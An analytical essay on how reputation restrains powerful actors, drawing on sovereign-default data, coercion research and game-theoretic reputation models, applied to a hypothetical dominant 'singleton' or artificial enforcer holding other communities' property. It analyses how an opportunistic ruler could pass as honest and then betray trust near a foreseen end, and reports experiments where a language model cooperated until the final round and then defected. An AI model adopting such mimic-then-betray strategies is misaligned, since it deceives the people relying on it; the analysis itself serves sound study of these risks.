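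Direct measurements suggest that exclusion from credit after a default is usually temporary. Gelos, Sahay and Sandleris (2011), in *Sovereign Borrowing by Developing Countries*, used data on nearly 150 countries between 1980 and 2000. Governments that defaulted in the 1980s took four or five years on average to borrow abroad again, while those that defaulted in the 1990s took less than two. Defaults resolved quickly had no significant effect on a country's chance of borrowing.

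The penalty in higher interest rates also seems to fade. In *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, Borensztein and Panizza (2009) estimate that a defaulter's borrowing costs are about 4 percentage points higher in the first year and 2.5 points higher in the second, with no clear effect after that. Suppose a country owes half a year's income and persuades its creditors to cancel a third of the debt. It saves nearly 17 per cent of a year's income. If it then borrows 10 per cent of its income in each of the next two years, using ten-year bonds, the higher rates cost it about 6.5 per cent of a year's income in total. On those figures, the country would gain by defaulting. If governments are calculating correctly, something else must also be deterring them.

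Treating all defaults alike may hide part of their effect on later borrowing. Cruces and Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign Defaults*, calculated creditors' losses in 180 debt restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Countries that imposed bigger losses waited longer to borrow again and paid higher interest when they did. An extra loss of 22 percentage points was associated with interest rates about 1.5 points higher in the first year after the restructuring and still 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth. Lenders seem to remember the size of their losses as well as the default itself.

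These averages probably understate what default would cost a typical country, because the countries that would suffer most are the least likely to default. A short exclusion can also mean the threat worked. Philip II regained access to credit within a year or two because he agreed to pay much of what he owed. But countries that impose large losses may be in worse shape than others in ways the data do not capture, and lenders may be responding to that.

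If people respond in proportion to the damage, a ruler can limit their response by taking only a little at a time. Seizing the property of one minor community might reduce trust in the ruler only slightly and temporarily. Modern lenders can at least charge a defaulter more because they have other borrowers to choose from. A singleton's subjects could lend to one another, but only under laws that the singleton could change.

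### When the strong ask for something

Merchants and bankers usually deal with rulers who want to keep doing business with them. A much stronger state may instead back a demand with a threat of force. Scholars call such a threat compellent if it demands that the target do something, and deterrent if it demands that the target refrain. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical success rate of compellent threats at only 35 per cent.

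*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) examines why coercive threats often fail even though states usually make them against much weaker opponents. *Militarized Compellent Threats* describes Sechser's dataset of these threats from 1918 to 2001, but *Goliath's Curse* bases its explanation on a bargaining model. A state that gives in acquires a reputation for doing so, which may invite further demands, so it has to consider what else it might lose later as well as what the stronger state is demanding now.

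A promise to ask for nothing more would remove this worry if the target could believe it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) explains that successful coercion requires a credible assurance of restraint as well as a credible threat. Great strength makes the threat more convincing, but it also makes further demands easier.

In Sechser's model, the stronger state can solve the problem by asking for less or offering something in return. Suppose it demands land worth 10 to the target, and resisting would cost the target 30. If the target expects giving in to lead to later losses of 25, giving in would cost it 35 in total, so it resists. A payment of slightly more than 5 would make giving in the better choice. But if the stronger state thinks the target fears later losses of only 15, it sees no need to pay anything, and its threat fails. Sechser argues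 that military strength makes such mistakes more likely.

Sechser illustrates the argument with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. The Soviet Union wanted Finnish land near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered a larger area of less valuable land in exchange. Finland had fewer than 4 million people and the Soviet Union about 170 million, but Finland refused, and the Soviet army invaded. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had agreed to Soviet bases that autumn. The Soviet Union annexed all three the following year, which suggests the Finns had good reason to worry.

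A single crisis cannot show how often this happens. Strong states may also fail because they demand too much, or because weak states willing to give in do so before anyone has to threaten them openly.

In Sechser's model, the reputation belongs to the weaker side, but the stronger side is hurt by being unable to make a believable promise. The Soviet Union had to fight a damaging war for land it had hoped to get by negotiation. A singleton would lose much less, because nobody could put up a serious fight. Still, if it demanded a tenth of the leavers' property and promised to leave the rest alone, the leavers might doubt the promise and hide or destroy what they could, or stop building anything worth taking. A singleton that wanted a share of that property would then have a reason to build a record of making one demand and stopping.

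## What happens to reputation when the end is foreseen?

A good record is no use to a ruler once its dealings with other people have stopped. If the ruler knows when they will stop, that knowledge can undermine its promises long before then. Economists work out how long before by using backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first.

### The chain store

The best-known example comes from *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), which describes a chain with a branch in each of 20 towns, where local competitors may open one after another. The chain earns 5 in any town where it has no competitor. If a competitor opens, the chain can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war and earn nothing. Competitors gain by opening if the chain shares and lose if it fights.

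The chain shares every market and earns 40, even though it would earn 85 if price wars in the first three towns frightened off the other 17 competitors. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share. The twentieth competitor knows this and opens regardless of what happened earlier. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore achieve nothing, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town in turn.

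Selten accepted the logic but found it hard to believe that anyone would act on it, and he called the disagreement between the theory and plausible behaviour disturbing. He thought explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. Trockel (1986) notes that the formal analysis of the game does not confirm the deterrence Selten found plausible. The chain wants a reputation for aggression and the enforcer wants one for restraint, but either is useful only while somebody is still deciding how to respond to it.

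### A promise with an end date

In the example of the leavers, the enforcer can seize property worth 100 or keep trade worth 6 a year. Suppose it is very patient, with a discount factor of 0.98. If the trade went on for ever, it would be worth 294, and the enforcer would have ample reason to keep its promise. If the trade will stop after N more years, it is worth 294 × (1 − 0.98ᴺ).

| Years of trade left | Value of that trade to the enforcer now |
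|---|---|
| 60 | 207 |
| 40 | 163 |
| 21 | 102 |
| 20 | 98 |
| 10 | 54 |
| 1 | 6 |

So even if the enforcer's partners would keep trading until the last day, the threat of losing them is too weak to restrain it once 20 or fewer years remain. From then on, an enforcer that had to choose between seizing now and never seizing would seize.

The enforcer may do even better by waiting. While its partners keep trading, a year's delay costs it about 2 in interest on the 100 but brings in trade worth nearly 6. If the property will stay within reach, the enforcer therefore takes it on the last day, after the last delivery. The 20-year mark matters when the enforcer has to hurry because the leavers are about to move out of reach or its partners are about to withdraw.

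The enforcer's partners may well want to withdraw, because an enforcer with no future trade to protect might rob them too. With 60 years of trade ahead, they would be wise to stop after year 59. But then the enforcer has nothing to lose once it has received that year's deliveries, so it seizes in year 59 instead. Its partners foresee this and stop after year 58. Each step moves the breach a year earlier, until it reaches the present.

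More cautious partners would need only three steps of reasoning to undo all 60 years of trade. If they withdraw as soon as the promise becomes unsafe, with 20 years to go, trade effectively ends 40 years from now. The promise then becomes unsafe 20 years from now, so they withdraw at that point instead. But if only 20 years of trade remain, the promise is already unsafe today, so they withdraw now.

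A last-day seizure only requires the enforcer to know the date. But the breach moves all the way back to the start only if everyone knows the date, knows that the others know it, and so on through as many layers as there are steps.

The argument also requires everyone to keep expecting the enforcer to do whatever benefits it most at every later point, even after it has surprised them. That is a strange belief to hold about an enforcer that has just honoured ten departures when the theory predicted it would honour none. Rosenthal, who discussed the chain store in a 1981 article, argued that players should assign their own probabilities to each later choice and reason backwards from those. A partner who thinks the enforcer will probably keep its word next year may then sensibly go on trading.

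Finally, what people do in the last year must not depend on what the enforcer did before. Whatever its record, partners stay away if they expect to lose their goods and trade if they risk nothing. In either case, seizing property the year before cannot reduce the last year's trade.

### An end that nobody can date

Often nobody knows when dealings will end. Suppose there is a 97 per cent chance each year that trade will continue for another year, and that when it ends, the leavers' property also passes out of the enforcer's reach. Next year's trade is then worth less to the enforcer for two reasons: it comes later, and it may not come at all. To allow for both, we multiply the discount factor by the chance of continuing:

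0.98 × 0.97 = 0.951

This is above the 0.943 needed for the promise to hold, so the enforcer keeps its word. If the chance of continuing is only 95 per cent, the product is 0.931 and the enforcer seizes. The promise holds as long as the yearly chance of ending is at most about 3.7 per cent.

If trade has a 97 per cent chance of continuing each year, it lasts another 32 years on average. Trade known to last exactly 32 years is worth more to the enforcer today, 140 against 115, because the early years are certain. But an enforcer that knows the end date will break its promise in the last year if it still can, and if everyone reasons backwards from that year, it will break the promise at once.

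An enforcer that cannot tell when the end will come never reaches a year in which seizing would leave it better off. Every year, it would gain 100 by seizing and lose trade worth 115.

Better forecasting can give the enforcer a safe time to seize property. Suppose the chance of continuing is still 97 per cent, but the enforcer learns a year ahead that trade is about to end. Once it learns this, it has less than 6 to lose, so it seizes the property. Trade lasts as long on average as before, and the enforcer is no greedier or less patient. The leavers lose their property only because the enforcer knows more. An enforcer that wanted to be trusted might prefer not to make such forecasts, but it would have trouble proving that it had not.

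Uncertainty about when trade will end protects the leavers much less if the enforcer can still reach their property afterwards. The enforcer can then benefit from the trade for as long as it lasts and seize the property once trade has ended. It has no reason to seize the property sooner, even if the chance of trade continuing each year is only 95 per cent. At 97 per cent, the leavers would keep their property for about 32 years on average and then lose it.

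### When a known end does less harm

Cooperation can survive a known end in some games. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves a folk theorem for games with a fixed number of rounds. If the game is long enough and some weak conditions hold, players can achieve almost any average result that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on him.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) explains how players can deter cheating even when they know which round is the last. Each player must prefer some equilibria of the one-round game to others. The players can then agree to spend the last few rounds in equilibria that everyone likes, but if somebody cheats earlier, they spend those rounds in the equilibrium he likes least. Nobody gains by departing from either plan alone, so the threat is believable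 even in the last round. The closing phase has a fixed length, so in a long game it hardly affects the average payoff.

For example, the enforcer's partners might use either its technical standards or their own. Either choice is stable if nobody wants to switch alone. Suppose the enforcer gains 15 a year more when everyone uses its standards, and its partners threaten to use their own in the closing years if it ever seizes property. With eight closing years, the enforcer would lose about 110 by seizing property, which is enough to deter it from taking 100. But it could still seize property late in that period, when it had only a few of those years left to lose. So the leavers would have to be out of reach before the closing years began.

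It may be enough for one player to have something at stake at the end. If the others can influence him, they may be able to use his conduct to influence a second player, and then a third. In Smith's three-player example, the first player has something to lose in a game of any length, the second only if the game has at least 5 rounds, and the third only if it has at least 19. Smith also proves that a player whom nobody can influence in this way gets the same payoff as in a single round, however long the game lasts. In the chain-store game, nobody can influence the chain in this way.

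Partners may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. If changing standards hurts them as well as the enforcer, both sides would do better to forget the seizure. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, accept that such renegotiation can undermine equilibria in finite games. They find that the equilibria that survive it may leave only one possible average result in a very long game.

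*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes the economist Roy Radner's idea that cooperation can occur in a finite game if players are satisfied with coming close to the most they could get. An enforcer with 200 years of trade ahead of it might be satisfied with this. Its trade is worth 289 today, and planning to seize the property on the last day would add less than 2 to that. But when that day comes, it will have 100 to gain from the seizure and nothing to lose. Radner's idea helps the leavers only if the enforcer judges its conduct over the whole 200 years and does not reconsider at the end.

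The backward reasoning can also break down when people are unsure what others know. If only the enforcer knows the date, its partners go on trading and it seizes on the last day. If both sides know the date but the partners think the enforcer does not, they may trust it for longer than they should. Doubt about whether the enforcer is selfish can have a similar effect.

### What people do in the last round

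Most experiments on this question use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When everyone knows how many rounds there will be, backward induction implies that selfish players will defect in every round.

Embrey and colleagues had students at New York University play 20 or 30 such games, each against a new, randomly chosen partner. A game lasted either four or eight rounds, and the students knew which. In every version, both players earned 51 in a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22. In the difficult version, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator 5.

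The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in the first and last rounds.

| Version | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, eight rounds | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Easy, four rounds | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Difficult, four rounds | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

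In the longer games, students learned to cooperate more at the start and less at the end. Most settled on cooperating until a certain round, or until the other player defected, and then defecting. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down (apart from the first) moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants.

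This looks like very slow backward induction. When the researchers fitted a model of learning to each student and simulated 1,000 games, first-round cooperation could still be above 80 per cent in the easy eight-round version, but it soon fell below 10 per cent in the other three.

A distant end seems to support trust mainly because people have more to gain from it, and less because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. First-round cooperation was about the same in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game, although the longer game requires twice as many steps of reasoning. Embrey and colleagues had chosen the payoffs so that these two games were equally risky. In both, cooperating until the other player defects beats always defecting only if there is at least a 41 per cent chance that the other player is doing the same. That threshold is 19 per cent in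 the easy eight-round game and 100 per cent in the difficult four-round game. In the enforcer's case, this would favour starting to trade even with a known end, but it would not help whoever was still exposed in the last round.

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer experiment, reported in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited people online to play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 weekdays, and the 94 who finished played about 375 games each. For about a week, the first defection came earlier and earlier in the game, but after that its timing stayed roughly the same. This seems to be because 36 of the 94 almost never defected first, even though they earned clearly less than the others. The others had a fair chance of meeting one of these players, so cooperating for most of the game remained worthwhile.

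A singleton's subjects have no such pool of partners. They deal with the same enforcer every time, so their treatment depends on whether it would behave like those 36 people or like the other 58. The participants were also playing for small sums against equals, so even the 36 might have behaved differently with a fortune at stake.

People seem to anticipate how others will behave near the end. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. The players' expectations were generally accurate, and they expected cooperation to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one.

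### Language models that know when the game ends

Experiments on language models have found much larger differences between players. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on a range of games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions stated how many rounds there would be, usually ten.

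Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth and last. Its written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation until the ninth round, then turned to strategy and defection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round and about 57 per cent in the last. People in similar experiments cooperated 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round.

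Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like an enforcer that keeps its word only while others can still respond. Its behaviour in the first nine rounds would have given a partner little warning. The Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso points out that they may simply not have applied backward induction. The estimates for the most advanced models are rough, because each model played each fixed strategy only once.

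Other models respond to a known end less consistently. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation within groups of three agents collapsed in the final rounds of a ten-round game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in a game where four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the number of rounds was uncertain than when it was fixed, but it gave about as much as usual in a round it knew to be the last. People playing the same game reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. The model apparently distinguished the two kinds of game without working backwards from the end.

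Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, also tested fairly small models in ten-round games. Cooperation often broke down at irregular points, without the human pattern of cooperating first and defecting later. Some models trained to reason step by step calculated which choice scored highest in the current round and ignored later rounds. One such model defected later when reminded that this approach might not give the highest total score. A model of this kind can therefore be a poor partner long before the end, because it lacks the foresight that makes reputation valuable.

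Results are also mixed when the end is uncertain. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in games that had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. At 75 per cent, Google's Gemini mentioned the time horizon in nearly all of its explanations. OpenAI's model mentioned it less often and kept cooperating to try to build trust. Under standard payoffs, a player who cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, then 1 instead of 3 in each later round. The threat of retaliation therefore works only if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent, and in these games it was just 25 per cent.

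*Coopshift* (2026) compares the two kinds of ending more directly. The researchers gave models the same record of 40 earlier rounds and asked for one more decision. One version of the instructions said this was the last round. The other said there was a 99 per cent chance of another, that the model's choice would be visible in future rounds, and that the goal was to earn as many points as possible in the long run. The second version made models cooperate more in a game about sharing a common resource and less in some other games. Its effect also depended on how developers had trained the model.

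A model may also cooperate in the last round only because it does not know that the round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time through the fifteenth and final round. The researchers first compared this with what backward induction predicts, but later corrected themselves because they had not told the models how long the game would last.

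### Which ends could a dominant power foresee?

The players in these experiments knew when a game would end only if the researchers told them. A dominant power would have to work out for itself when its dealings might end, which would be easier for some kinds of ending than for others.

The last departure is probably the easiest end to foresee. The enforcer honours departures partly so that communities still inside its order will believe they can leave too, and will work and invest accordingly. Once every community that might leave has gone, nobody inside relies on the promise that they can leave. A power that controls territory and taxation can count the communities that remain, just as the chain store can count its towns. If there are twelve and nobody can found another, the twelfth to leave has little to protect it. Letting the eleventh go then does little to reassure the twelfth, and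 the same reasoning applies back towards the first. If people can keep founding new communities, no departure is certain to be the last.

The enforcer's subjects might also gradually stop being useful to it. Suppose that trade is worth 6 next year and 3 per cent less every year after that. All future trade is worth 119 today, so the enforcer would not seize property worth 100. In six years the remaining trade will be worth only 99, less than the property. A constant 3 per cent chance of a sudden end, by contrast, would leave the promise just as strong every year. If the enforcer's partners foresee the decline and plan to leave after six years, the trade they offer before then is worth less than 36, so the promise is already unsafe. An artificial enforcer that could predict how fast its own abilities would grow might see this decline coming long before it happened.

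It would be harder to foresee when people will have nothing more to offer. If the enforcer wants their archives or existing skills, it can estimate how long it will take to learn them, but if it wants their future discoveries, nobody can say which will be the last. Leavers and their trading partners would therefore be safer supplying a continuing flow of new work than handing over a fixed stock of knowledge. Even so, property still within the enforcer's reach would be at risk once the flow stopped, whether or not anyone had foreseen the date.

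## Can doubt about a ruler's true character keep it honest?

Selten's chain store yields to every competitor without a fight because they all know exactly what it wants. Two articles published together in 1982 found that a very small doubt about what the chain wants can reverse this result. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose that competitors see a slight chance that the chain enjoys price wars. A chain that hates them can then gain by fighting its first few competitors, because later ones may think it enjoys them, whereas sharing even one market would show everybody that it doesn't.

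Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, use a different doubt. Their chain certainly loses money on a price war, but competitors allow a small chance that they have misunderstood it and that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. This doubt works just as well. As it shrinks towards zero, price wars become very rare, but the fear of one still keeps some competitors away.

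An opportunistic enforcer could use the same trick to pass for a commitment type, which always keeps its word.

### Counting back from the last round

Suppose an enforcer deals with one community a year, and everyone knows how many communities are left. A community that trusts the enforcer gains 1 if the enforcer keeps its word and loses 1 if the enforcer cheats. A community that stays away gets nothing, so it needs at least even odds of honest treatment to trust the enforcer. The enforcer earns 1 by keeping its word, 2 by cheating and nothing if the community stays away. Everyone sees how it treated the earlier communities. People assign probability p to the enforcer being a commitment type.

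In the last round an opportunist cheats, so the last community trusts the enforcer only if p is at least one half.

With two rounds left and p below one half, an opportunist that cheats reveals itself and earns nothing in the last round. But if opportunists always kept their word in this round, doing so would leave the last community's belief at p, and that community would stay away. So an opportunist keeps its word with the probability that raises the last community's belief to exactly one half when it does. By Bayes' rule, that belief is p divided by the overall chance that the enforcer keeps its word, so the overall chance must be 2p. The community with two rounds left trusts the enforcer if 2p is at least one half, which means p must be at least one quarter.

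The same step works for any number of rounds. Write t(k) for the lowest p at which a community trusts the enforcer with k rounds left. The enforcer's honesty has to raise belief to t(k − 1), so the overall chance of honesty is p/t(k − 1). This is at least one half if p is at least half of t(k − 1), so

t(k) = (1/2)ᵏ

If communities needed a probability s of honest treatment instead of one half, the threshold would be sᵏ. The table shows both cases.

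| Rounds left | Prior needed if communities want even odds | Prior needed if they want 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% |
| 44 | practically zero | 1% |

If communities start with a 1 per cent belief that the enforcer is truly honest, an opportunist always keeps its word while at least eight rounds remain. With seven left, an opportunist cheats about a third of the time, but the community still trusts the enforcer because the overall chance of honest treatment is 64 per cent. After that, each community is indifferent between trusting and refusing, and trusts with probability one half. The first refusal ends trust for good, because the enforcer then gets no chance to prove itself.

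Kreps and Wilson find the same thresholds for their chain store. In their example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys fighting keeps competitors out until about ten markets are left.

Leavers would probably want much better than even odds, because they risk everything they own. If they insist on 90 per cent, a 1 per cent prior protects them only until the last 44 rounds.

Until the final rounds, an opportunistic enforcer behaves exactly like one that is honest by nature, so an enforcer's conduct gives no evidence about which kind it is. After a hundred honoured promises, people still think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is honest by nature. They trust it because they know an opportunist would have too much to lose by cheating.

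A reputation for toughness also requires less sacrifice than one for honesty. While the reputation works, nobody challenges the chain, so it fights no price wars. The enforcer has to turn down an extra payoff of 1 every year to keep its reputation for honesty.

The result depends on how people interpret good behaviour. Kreps and Wilson found other equilibria, in which competitors take fighting as a sign of weakness, and ruled them out as implausible. If the public similarly thought that only a schemer would keep such a spotless record, an enforcer could not win them over.

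Doubt about a ruler's character can keep it honest even when everyone knows when its dealings will end, but not if the ruler is too impatient. In Kreps and Wilson's model with discounting, a weak chain store gives in to the first competitor if its discount factor is below 1/(1 + a), where a is the value of an undisturbed market and a price war costs 1. This is the same threshold as G/(G + c), with G = 1 and c = a, so the enforcer in the example of the leavers would still need a discount factor of about 0.943.

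### A floor under the ruler's earnings

When dealings have no end, the folk theorem allows distrust of a ruler to be self-fulfilling. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, show that a patient ruler can escape this distrust if there is any chance at all that it is the right commitment type, here one that always acts honestly.

A ruler's Stackelberg payoff is what it would earn if it could visibly commit in advance to the conduct it would most like others to expect. In every equilibrium, a patient enough ruler earns almost that much or more.

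Suppose the enforcer keeps its word every year, whatever anyone expects. A community that stays away must think the chance of honest conduct is below one half. When people then see the enforcer act honestly, their belief that it is a commitment type at least doubles. Starting from 1 per cent, six doublings take that belief past one half, so at most six communities can stay away, in whatever years they do so.

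Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the general formula. If the prior is μ and people stay away when they put the chance of honesty at π or less, they can do so at most ln μ/ln π times. If κ is that number, d the discount factor, u* the Stackelberg payoff and m the least the ruler can earn while behaving honestly, its average payoff is at least

dᵏu* + (1 − dᵏ)m, with k = κ

This assumes the worst case, in which all the bad years come first. If a trusted year is worth 1 and a distrusted one nothing, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.98 and a prior of 1 per cent earns at least 0.98⁶, or 89 per cent, of what it would earn if everyone always trusted it. With a prior of one in a million, there could be 19 bad years, and the ruler would earn at least 68 per cent.

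This reasoning works only if people can see honest conduct even when they refuse to deal with the ruler. In the trust game they cannot, because the round ends when a community refuses. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying for games in which one side moves first. In such games, permanent distrust can survive.

A singleton can show that it is trustworthy more easily than a shopkeeper in one respect, because it doesn't have to wait for people to choose to deal with it. It could rob them anyway, so they can see whether it leaves their property alone. But if the property is small, leaving it alone is little evidence of good character, since an opportunist would do the same.

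The proof also assumes that each community cares only about its own round. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, lists forward-looking opponents as one of two things that can break the result. A long-lived community that expected fair treatment might still refuse to trade now because of how others would respond later. In CEIBS's *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, several long-lived opponents can severely restrict a dominant player's ability to build a reputation. Communities that last for generations look more like these opponents than like customers who visit a shop once.

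### Which character do people suspect?

A small doubt helps only if it is the right kind. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* points out that a slight chance that the chain store always shares its markets would change nothing. It also describes a theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin that if players in a long enough game of simultaneous moves have a suitably chosen small doubt about one another, almost any result better for everyone than a one-round equilibrium is possible.

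Kreps and Wilson admitted that an analyst might get any result by choosing the doubt cleverly, and that game theory could not help with the choice. So the 1 per cent in the example is an assumption about what people find believable. Someone who thought the enforcer might be the kind that honours small departures and seizes large ones would not be reassured by a long list of small departures it had honoured.

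A ruler might instead want a reputation for keeping its word, whatever it has promised. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, model a long-lived player that announces what it will do before each round. An honest type announces whatever suits it, then does it if it can. An opportunist can announce one thing and do another. Others see the current announcement and whether the player kept its earlier ones.

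Under some conditions, both types of player can secure almost as much as if they could commit to a course of action in advance. This would let an enforcer announce an emergency tax in advance without losing trust. One condition is that each of the player's options, including cheating, sometimes turns out to be impossible. If every option is always possible, then in some equilibria both types earn only the lowest payoff that others can force on them. A singleton that can always seize property doesn't meet this condition.

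### Reputations that wear away

The results so far assume that everyone sees exactly what the ruler does. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) assume instead that people see only a noisy sign of it. They prove that if the ruler has a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium of a single round, people will almost certainly learn its type eventually.

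Suppose that leavers' goods go missing by accident in 10 per cent of departures, and in 60 per cent when the enforcer secretly tries to steal them. People are 99 per cent sure that the enforcer is honest, and they expect an opportunist to try to steal every time. One loss lowers their confidence to 94 per cent. If they had been 99.99 per cent sure, their confidence would have fallen only to 99.94 per cent. Once people are nearly certain that the enforcer is honest, a single theft barely harms its reputation, so an opportunist steals now and then. Over many departures, losses rise above 10 per cent and reveal that it is stealing.

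This is compatible with the floor on earnings. The floor applies to the ruler's average payoff as seen from the start, and a patient ruler may keep its reputation for so long that losing it later hardly affects that average. But the loss matters greatly to a community that leaves after it.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing doubt about the ruler's character, such as a chance that it will change. In a monarchy, doubt returns whenever the crown passes to an heir whose character nobody knows yet, but a ruler that never dies and never changes its aims has no such source of new doubt.

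*Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) models the debt of a rather impatient government that switches back and forth, unseen, between a type that cannot default and one that can default whenever it likes. The type that can default borrows exactly as the other would and reveals itself only when it defaults, at random times. In the years after a default, the government's interest rate falls and its debt grows. This fits the evidence that the extra cost of borrowing after a default fades.

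Lenders can charge such a government for the risk, as Philip II's bankers did, but people who leave cannot. If an enforcer seizes their property at a random time, a long quiet period beforehand gives them no warning.

### When every type would gain by cheating

Perhaps nobody believes that a ruler could be honest by nature. In *Trust and betrayals*, Pei (2021) assumes that every type of seller would gain by cheating a trusting buyer, but that honesty costs some types less than others and buyers do not know each seller's cost.

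Cheating earns a seller 1, and honesty earns 1 − θ, where θ is the cost. Suppose that buyers need even odds and that θ is either 0.2 or 0.6. If buyers knew that it was 0.6, the seller could average at most 0.4 in equilibrium. If they are unsure, a patient seller can average up to

(1 − 0.5 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.62

The first term is what the seller would earn if it could commit to being honest half the time and buyers always trusted it. The fraction, about 0.89, is the share of the time that buyers trust it. Buyers sometimes distrust it because even the low-cost seller needs a reason to be honest.

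The greedy seller does well by building up trust, exploiting it and building it up again. Pei proves that when sellers earn close to the most they can, no type always behaves honestly when trusted. Buyers put up with this because they lose only one purchase at a time, and honest sales make up for the dishonest ones. Leavers could not, because they could lose everything at once. Pei's result also concerns the most a seller can earn, so it does not rule out equilibria in which buyers never trust the seller.

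### When conduct can end the game

All these arguments allow the ruler a few bad years in which to build a reputation. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, asks what happens if the ruler may not survive those years. A long-lived ruler faces new, short-lived subjects each year, and both sides' actions determine the chance that their dealings continue. Once dealings end, they never resume and the ruler earns nothing more. Luo leaves out discounting, so the ruler is as patient as possible and values the future less than the present only because dealings might end.

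If people were certain to keep dealing with such a ruler, six years of distrust would do it almost no harm. But if each distrustful year brings a 30 per cent chance that people overthrow the ruler or leave for good, the chance that neither happens in six such years is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. More patience would not help, because the ruler may no longer be there by the time people would trust it.

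Luo finds two conditions that restore the reputational payoff. One concerns the ruler's incentives. It must prefer honesty after allowing for the effect of its conduct on survival:

h(v + V) > s(w + W)

Here h is the chance that dealings survive the year if the ruler keeps its word, and s is the chance if it cheats. Its gains this year are v if it is honest and w if it cheats. V is the value of having everyone's trust from next year on, and W is the most it could get once people know it is an opportunist. The inequality has to hold for every response that subjects might sensibly make while they are unsure of its type.

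Suppose that honesty earns 6 a year and gives the ruler a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year. V and the left side are then both 54. Cheating brings 100 if the ruler survives, and nothing afterwards. If the ruler's chance of surviving after cheating is 60 per cent, cheating is worth 60 and the ruler cheats, even though it does not discount the future. If a greater danger of revolt lowers that chance to 50 per cent, cheating is worth 50 and the ruler keeps its word.

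The other condition is that the subjects' actions depend only on their beliefs about the ruler's type. Economists call an equilibrium of this kind Markov. If both conditions hold, only one equilibrium outcome is possible, and in it an opportunist always behaves like the commitment type.

Without the second condition, subjects could later reward a ruler for having revealed itself as an opportunist. The ruler might then reveal itself immediately, even if that would almost certainly end the game. Luo proves that the ruler's payoff in such an equilibrium can be close to zero, even when honest dealing would have been worth an enormous amount to it.

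The table compares the ruler's payoff in four cases, assuming that honesty meets the incentive condition.

| What subjects know | They respond only to their beliefs about its type | They may respond to anything in the past |
|---|---|---|
| They are unsure of its type | The Stackelberg payoff | Possibly almost nothing |
| They know it is an opportunist | What it gets by cheating every year | Anything between that and the Stackelberg payoff |

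Luo's second condition excludes some equilibria that are rather contrived, since they require subjects to coordinate on rewarding a ruler they know to be an opportunist. But it also excludes trigger strategies, in which people stop trading with a known opportunist only because it has cheated. If the condition held exactly, doubt about the ruler's type would be the only thing keeping an opportunist honest.

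Luo applies the result to a chain store that might lose its position by sharing a market. If sharing is dangerous enough compared with fighting, the only Markov equilibrium outcome is that the chain would always fight and no competitor enters. Without the Markov condition, the same danger allows equilibria in which the chain earns next to nothing.

The argument also applies to governments that punish failed rebels. If a successful rebel gains 1 and a failed one loses c, the government can deter rebellion only if, on average, it could withstand an attack by more than a share 1/(1 + c) of the population. That share is one half when c is 1 and one quarter when c is 3. A government slightly below this threshold almost certainly falls in the first year, while one slightly above it may last a long time.

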